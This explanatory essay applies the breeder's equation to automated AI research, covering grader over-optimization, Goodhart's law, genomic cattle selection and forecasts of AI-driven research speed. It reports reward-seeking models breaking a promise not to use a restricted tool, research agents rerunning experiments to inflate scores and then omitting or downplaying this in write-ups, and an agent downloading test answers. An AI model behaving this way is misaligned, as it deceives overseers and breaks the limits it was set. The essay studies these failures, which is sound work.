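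A model may also learn *reward-seeking*, which is more general than a particular shortcut. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. It is hard to detect because it behaves the same as a well-intentioned model wherever the grader rewards the right behavior, and scoring both models again with the same grader doesn't help tell them apart.

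In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow their grader or their developers or users by changing what the models believed each preferred. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating that its grader rewarded one behavior and that its developers or users preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The more each copy followed its supposed grader, the more reward-seeking they judged the model to be.

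They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't complete the task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
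|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model also became more likely to follow the grader across 14 coding tests in which the preferences concerned harmless style choices. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents put two other authorities, such as users and developers, in conflict, so the growing effect was specific to the grader.

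The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies were partly known. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to hack its rewards raised the average effect from 33 to 86 percentage points. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller increase for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly. But as a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break promises much less often than usual, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

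Reward-seeking may not increase in every training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a short course project on a different model, so it doesn't contradict the o3 result, but it suggests that the result depends on the model or its training.

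Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler mathematical model. The paper assumes that reasoning about the grader earns more reward at first, and that this habit transfers between environments, while most skills help only where the AI learned them. Each added environment then reinforces the habit, and with enough environments it can take over even if it was initially very rare. These assumptions may not hold in real training, where many useful skills also transfer.

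### Over-optimizing a learned grader

Many systems score candidates with a reward model trained to imitate human ratings. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when selection on such scores becomes very strong. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They either chose whichever of N answers a small model scored highest or trained a language model to raise the small model's score. As they optimized harder, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

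For the best of N answers, they found that the true reward roughly followed

true reward = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1) ÷ N)

with α and β depending on the reward model. The quantity d measures how far selection moves the answers from what the language model would normally write, and it grows almost in proportion to the selection intensity. From N = 100 to N = 10,000, for example, d rises from 1.9 to 2.9 and the intensity from 2.5 to 3.9, an increase of about half in each case. The formula is therefore similar to the breeder's equation, in which the gain is proportional to the intensity, but with a penalty proportional to its square. The true reward peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. Larger reward models, trained on more data, generally lost less to over-optimization.

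These experiments used a simulated standard and models that are now old. More recent work confirms the problem but suggests it is often mild when a loop only picks among answers. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that choosing the best of N answers with an imperfect reward model can fail when N is large, and proposed a selection rule that avoids this failure by being more cautious about uncertain scores. In Gui and colleagues' tests, described earlier, high-scoring answers were rarely worse than average.

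### Types of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, and the cases in this section fit them fairly well.

| Type | How the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score reflects error as well as merit | The winner's score is partly luck |
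| Extremal | The measure works in the normal range but not at extreme scores | Strong selection on a reward model lowers true quality |
| Causal | The measure usually rises with the goal, but raising it directly doesn't advance the goal | Choosing the option that is always right in LiveMathematicianBench |
| Adversarial | An agent with a different aim manipulates the measure | A reward-seeking model does what it expects the grader to reward |

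The breeder's equation describes only the regressional type, which makes gains smaller than they look. If the errors are normally distributed, stronger selection still helps. With the other three types, stronger selection can make the result worse. An evaluation can have several of these problems at once. For example, a reward model's scores contain ordinary errors and may also become unreliable at the extremes.

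Trait hitchhiking can happen without any of these failures. A loop can improve exactly what its developers wanted and still spread an unwanted trait, as happened when dairy breeders raised milk yields.

### Checks for luck, exploits and real gains

Testing a candidate in several ways can usually show where its gain came from.

| Source of the gain | Same items again | Repaired test | Removing changes one at a time |
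|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Disappears | Disappears | No change has a clear effect |
| Exploit | Remains | Disappears | Often one change explains most of it |
| Real improvement | Remains | Remains | One or several changes matter |

Testing on fresh questions from the same benchmark shows whether a gain came from luck, but it may miss an exploit because the new questions usually share the same grader and faults. The gains in Zeng and colleagues' audit had mostly persisted on held-out questions. A different benchmark is a stronger test, but even a real improvement may disappear there if the tasks need other skills. Repairing the original benchmark avoids this ambiguity, if someone can find the fault.

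One way to check a benchmark for faults is to remove the information its tasks should require. SearchQA is meant to test whether models can answer questions from search results. Zeng and colleagues deleted all the search results from a repaired version. One model's score fell from 84.2% to 81.9%, and the other two models' scores rose slightly. A higher score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model uses search results better.

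Removing changes one at a time can miss an exploit that appears twice. If two sentences in a prompt both ask for a bare number, deleting either one may have no effect. Adding each sentence separately to the original prompt would reveal the exploit. The audit tested its rules this way. However, this method misses changes that work only in combination.

When there are only a few changes, researchers can test every combination. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) did this for language models trained through reinforcement learning to answer questions by searching. It divided the task into reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing the query and extracting the answer. Either the original or the trained model could do each part, which gave 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Each part's share of the gain was its Shapley value, the average improvement from switching that part to the trained model, over every order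 in which the four switches could happen.

Training improved results by up to 32 points, but better search queries accounted for at most 15% of the gain. Answer extraction accounted for more of the gain in larger models and in models that already gave well-formatted answers. Because the score counted only exact matches, some of the extraction gain might come from matching the expected wording. Grading the same answers by meaning would help show whether it did.

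These checks require more runs when the effect is smaller. In the running example, a shortcut that adds 30 points is obvious from one run with it and one without. Reliably detecting a real improvement of 1 point would take about 141 runs of each version.

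## Estimating the pace of automated research

Checking for luck and exploits can establish that a gain is real. How quickly real gains add up also depends on how long each round takes. The crop breeders' version of the equation, which divides by the cycle time L, gives the rate:

gain per unit time = i × r × σ ÷ L

AI can change all four terms. It can propose more candidates (i), test them more thoroughly (r), suggest more varied ideas (σ), and write and debug experiments faster (L). Some of these changes help far more than others.

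### Many candidates or many rounds

Going from 10 to 10,000 candidates per round raises the selection intensity from 1.54 to 3.85, which multiplies the gain per round by only about 2.5. Each halving of the cycle time doubles the rate of gain, if experiments can run that fast.

Suppose the loop in the running example can run 100 experiments a day and always edits the latest winner. The table shows its expected gain after one day. In the last column, the average edit is 0.5 points worse than its parent.

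| How the loop divides 100 experiments | Edits as good as their parent on average | Edits 0.5 points worse on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round of 100 | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| 4 rounds of 25 | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 rounds of 10 | 4.9 points | −0.1 points |
| 33 rounds of 3 | 8.8 points | −7.7 points |

Many small rounds are much better when edits do no harm on average, because each round starts from a better parent. If edits usually do harm, a small noisy round can lose more than it gains, though a stricter acceptance rule would avoid some of that loss.

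Small rounds also require fast experiments. For ten rounds to fit into a day, each experiment has to finish within 2.4 hours. Spreading a training run over more chips can shorten it, but only up to a point, because its steps have to run in sequence. Beyond that point, extra chips only make it possible to test more candidates at once.

A loop can also save time by testing less. Halving the testing time doubles the noise variance, which lowers accuracy in the running example from 0.32 to 0.23. If testing takes up the whole cycle, the rate therefore rises by 45% instead of doubling. The benefit is smaller when other steps take time. If those steps take a hours and testing takes t hours, and noise is much larger than the true spread, the rate is proportional to √t ÷ (a + t). This is highest when t = a, meaning that testing takes about as long as all the other steps combined. When noise is smaller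 relative to the true spread, the best testing time is shorter.

### Genomic selection in cattle

Dairy breeders have traded accuracy for speed on a large scale. They used to wait about seven years for a bull to have enough daughters with milk records. *Genomic selection* predicts a young bull's merit from his DNA instead. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Enhancing Genetic Gain through Genomic Selection* that breeders fit a statistical model to animals with both DNA data and performance records. The model estimates the effect of each genetic marker, and adding up those effects gives a prediction for an animal with no records. Breeders can then select a bull at 12 months.

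The United States published its first official genomic evaluations in January 2009. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* reports that within a few years, most breedings used bulls that had only genomic evaluations. These predictions are less accurate than progeny tests, but *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that the generation interval in North America fell from six years to three for sires and from four to three for dams. If a progeny test has an accuracy of 0.9, a method that halves the interval needs an accuracy of only 0.45 to match the progeny test's yearly gain.

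*The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) compared bulls of three French breeds before and after the switch to genomic selection. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Breed | Generation interval divided by | Rise in yearly gain | Gain per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 1.7 | 50% | 12% lower |
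| Normande | 1.9 | 71% | 10% lower |
| Holstein | 2.0 | 33% | About a third lower |

Each generation gained less, but generations became so much shorter that yearly gains rose in all three breeds. Lower accuracy probably explains some of the drop in gain per generation, though selection intensity and genetic variation may have changed too.

American figures show a sharper rise but are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues report that the yearly gain in US Holstein bulls' net merit, an index of lifetime profit, rose from $19 in 2000–2004 to $48 in 2005–2009 and $85 in 2010–2014. The first increase came mostly before official genomic evaluations began, so something else must have contributed.

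Shorter breeding cycles can also use up genetic variation sooner. The average inbreeding coefficient of North American Holsteins rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016. Even so, Cobb and colleagues consider shorter cycles the most promising way for plant breeders to speed up progress without making their programs much larger.

In AI research, small training runs and models that predict experimental results serve a similar purpose to the DNA test. The accuracy of genomic predictions depends on how closely the candidates are related to the animals used to fit the model. Similarly, an AI predictor will probably need results from new full-size runs as candidates become less like its training examples.

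### More workers or more time

Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured how their research agent's results in machine-learning competitions depend on the number of parallel workers, each with its own GPU, and on running time. They fitted the formula

P = 100 × g ÷ (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

Here P is the average percentile rank against human competitors, t is the time in hours and N is the number of workers. The fitted values are α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854. The reported ranks are consistent with base-10 logarithms in the formula. The formula accounted for 98% of the variation across runs with one, two, four and eight workers over 72 hours.

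For a fixed budget of C GPU-hours, the product of the two logarithms is largest when βN = γt. The best number of workers is therefore √(γC ÷ β), which grows with the square root of the budget.

| Budget | Best number of workers | Hours | Predicted percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 GPU-hours | 10 | 19 | 74 |
| 1,920 GPU-hours | 32 | 60 | 82 |
| 19,200 GPU-hours | 102 | 188 | 88 |

The team's largest run used 576 GPU-hours, so the last two rows are extrapolations. The formula also assumes that performance approaches 100 with unlimited resources, which the experiments could not test.

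If every step ran twice as fast, eight workers could do two days' work in one. But the predicted rank after 24 hours would rise only from 74 to 77, because later improvements are harder to find. The rate form of the breeder's equation describes the pace at one moment, and σ and the quality of proposals can change during the search. A forecaster who projects a constant rate assumes that good proposals won't become rarer, though they did in the prompt-writing loops.

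Changing the language model had a larger effect. With Gemini 3.1, eight workers reached a rank of 71.7 in three hours, while with Gemini 3.0 they needed 24 hours to reach 71.8. The newer model therefore reached about the same rank in one-eighth of the time. Some of this advantage could come from memorization, since many winning competition solutions are public and the newer model's training data may include more of them.

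The formula also helped predict results for the new model, Gemini 3.1. Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept β from Gemini 3.0 and fitted the other two values to Gemini 3.1 runs with one or two workers. Their predictions for eight workers had a typical error of 3.6 percentile points. A forecaster may be able to calibrate such a formula with little compute, at least within one system and one kind of task.

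### What research agents can do so far

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks involving the code that runs finished models.

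These figures mainly concern cycle time. An agent that notices a failing run early saves hours, but someone still decided that the experiment was worth running. If tasks of this length take up half of a researcher's time, and agents complete 46% of them without using any of that time, the researcher's work would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.23) = 1.3 times as fast. The effect could be smaller if people must check the results, or larger if agents take on work that nobody would otherwise have done.

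*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether agents can invent a method themselves. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new way to train a language model further after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

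Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At equal training time, the part that counted under the task's rules achieved 15%, and it seemed to copy earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no useful improvement. The models failed mainly at proposing ideas, since neither produced a new one comparable to the human idea.

Both models also misused selection by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. In the running example, the best of ten runs of an unchanged method would appear 4.6 points better on average. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were, so a person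 would have to check everything before using the results.

GPT-6 Astra, which had evidently memorized details of SDPO, got the highest score by partly reimplementing it, but still scored below the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments, even though the method was known to work. Those negative results could have come from a faulty implementation, bad luck in the tests, or both.

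Premature rejection was the main problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional money for GPUs. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results.

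The agents completed all the engineering without help, including debugging GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents' starting ideas resembled the authors' own early approaches and were not their main criticism. The agents had dismissed those ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

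A good idea can easily fail a small test. If an idea is truly 1 point better and the measured gain has a noise standard deviation of 3 points, one test shows no gain 37% of the time. Averaging ten tests reduces that to 15%. The agents usually tried their most ambitious idea first, so when they rejected it too soon, they moved on to weaker ones. They could have tested more, because they spent less than half of their money for model calls in both runs.

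AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, but they listed serious and minor problems together. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than producing it, but they can't establish this from two bad papers, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software led to similar failures.

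Both studies are too small to estimate the pace of research. Owen and Bye describe one invention, and Kirgis and colleagues study two questions. They are better evidence of where agents fail, though newer models may already have improved.

### Why noise may not hold progress back

Evaluation noise limits the gains from selection, but AI research also depends on what agents propose, how they test it and what they learn from the results. There are several reasons to expect faster progress than the breeder's equation alone predicts.

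**Better proposals need less selection.** In the running example, picking the best of 100 candidates gains 0.79 points. A model whose average proposal is 1 point better gains more than that before any testing. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* gives an example from a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, got most of their improvement by shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas. Each solution ran 200 times, which reduces the noise by a factor of 14, so the comparison was unusually precise. But better proposals can also make noise matter more if everyone soon has the large improvements and only small ones remain.

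AI can already write graders and check their code, so it can help build more reliable tests, which would make selection more accurate. A-Evo Lab describes a loop whose candidates reached record scores on its development test without improving on a separate external target. The loop then searched for changes that lowered the misleading score and raised the external one. This correction is useful, but it turns the external target into another selection set.

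Designing a good evaluation from scratch seems harder. The evaluation nonprofit METR included this task in its latest tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI may therefore reduce noise in existing tests sooner than it improves their validity.

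The breeder's equation represents each experiment by one number, but a researcher can also read the logs to find out why an experiment failed. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an agent predicting magnetic interactions between atoms. Its score fell when it added a second prediction task to the training. A greedy loop would have discarded the change, but the agent found that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the error was still falling. It trained a larger model for longer and reached a bronze-medal score, then reached gold by combining the program with parts of a weaker one.

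This is one chosen example, but the team also tested interactive work more broadly. Agents that could run and debug code within an attempt ranked 5.5 percentile points higher after three hours than a version limited to single responses. The gap shrank to 2.3 points after 72 hours, so repeated selection eventually made up for much of what the simpler version couldn't learn within an attempt.

**Some fields have nearly exact scoring.** A computer can check a formal proof with certainty and measure a program's speed with little noise. In the running example, removing all noise would more than triple the gain per round. According to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that a system of about 10,000 agents had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution shows a singularity forming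 in finite time under smooth external forcing. OpenAI said that the search took about 88 hours and that formalizing and verifying the solution in the computer language Lean took another 17.

Even with exact checking, the system has to choose on uncertain evidence which unfinished approaches to pursue, because a proof checker can't determine which of them will succeed. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* also gives a mathematical model of how the benefit of trying n variants depends on the problem's difficulty. On the easiest problems, the speed of adaptation grows roughly with 2 log n, but on harder ones it approaches a ceiling.

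An exact score can also measure the wrong thing. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent beat the best published results on 11 of 20 tasks in AIRS-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The team inspected the programs and found only six of these results free of integrity concerns, so counting all 11 would have nearly doubled the number of successes. In the worst case, the agent had downloaded the answers to a test about financial documents and scored 100%.

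In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect rapid progress where success is easy to verify, such as in making AI systems faster and cheaper. But they doubt that this will lead to explosive progress across AI research. That depends largely on how many important problems researchers can turn into reliable scores, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider an open question.

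### Models of AI-driven progress

Forecasters usually model whole companies rather than individual loops. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an unusual look inside one company. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times that historical rate would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

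How easily a loop can double its rate again depends on what caused the first doubling. A loop that halved its cycle time could do so again until it reached the limits of its hardware. If it had instead gone from 10 to 1,000 candidates per round, doubling the selection intensity again would take roughly ten billion candidates. If the doubling came from better proposals, the next one would depend on how quickly the models themselves improve.

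Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier in response to METR's estimate. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This projection depends heavily on what happens when labor becomes abundant but computing power does not.

Kapoor and Narayanan point to Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can get. If AI makes half of the work 100 times as fast, the whole goes only about twice as fast. If it speeds up 90% of the work by that much, the whole goes about nine times as fast. This assumes that the remaining work stays the same, but researchers could reorganize projects to need less of it.

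Economic models allow for such substitution. A common form is

research output = taste × (a × compute^ρ + (1 − a) × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where taste is researchers' skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, a is the weight on compute and ρ describes how easily labor can replace compute. Suppose a is one half and the amount of compute is fixed. With ρ = −1, even unlimited labor can only double output. With ρ = −0.25, it can raise output up to 16-fold. As ρ approaches zero, the limit disappears, and 100 times as much labor gives ten times the output.

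Small differences in ρ therefore lead to very different forecasts, and the evidence about ρ is poor. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it from data on four AI companies. They found that labor could easily replace compute in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which accounted for experiments needing more compute as the largest models grow.

The breeder's equation helps explain what research taste adds when compute is scarce. Suppose an AI researcher can think of 1,000 ideas but can test only ten, once each. In the running example, choosing the ten at random and keeping the top scorer gives an expected gain of 0.49 points. If the researcher's predictions correlate at 0.5 with the ideas' true values, testing the ten most promising raises the expected gain to about 1.7 points. Even a correlation of 0.2 would raise it to about 1.0. Judging ideas before testing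 them adds a round of selection that uses almost no experimental compute, so automation could speed up research considerably if AI becomes good at judging them.

Models of whole companies usually have no separate term for evaluation noise. Human researchers have always worked with noisy experiments, so past rates of progress already reflect its effect, and leaving the term out matters less than it might seem. Noise would slow progress relative to that trend only if it became a larger problem, for example because the remaining improvements were smaller or AI produced many more candidates than anyone could test properly. Progress would speed up if AI reduced the resources needed for measurement faster than improvements became harder to find.

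### What a forecaster would have to measure

Counts of experiments, lines of code and completed tasks measure how much work AI does, but not how much better the resulting systems are. Predicting the pace would require estimating the terms in the equation and how they change over time.

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Cycle time | Record the hours spent proposing, coding, waiting for hardware, running and judging experiments |
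| Quality of proposals | Rescore a random sample of proposals, including rejected ones, against the incumbent every few months |
| Accuracy for the real goal | Try some average candidates at full size, not only the winners of small tests |
| Inheritance | Compare edits of good parents, edits of average parents and fresh proposals |
| Real gain | Score old and new systems on unused tests and inspect large gains for exploits |
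| AI's contribution | Assign similar projects at random to teams with and without AI, with equal compute |

The last measurement would be expensive. If the time needed for similar projects typically varies by a factor of two in either direction, reliably detecting a 1.3-fold speedup takes about 110 projects in each group, and detecting a twofold speedup takes about 16. A company that already relies on AI may be unwilling to have teams work without it, but could instead compare teams using newer models with teams using older ones.

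Outside forecasters have little of this information. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Companies can choose which results to publish, so the winner's curse may also inflate published success rates. CSET suggests indicators that policymakers could ask companies to track. These would be much more useful for forecasting if companies reported the same ones at regular intervals, whether or not they had improved.
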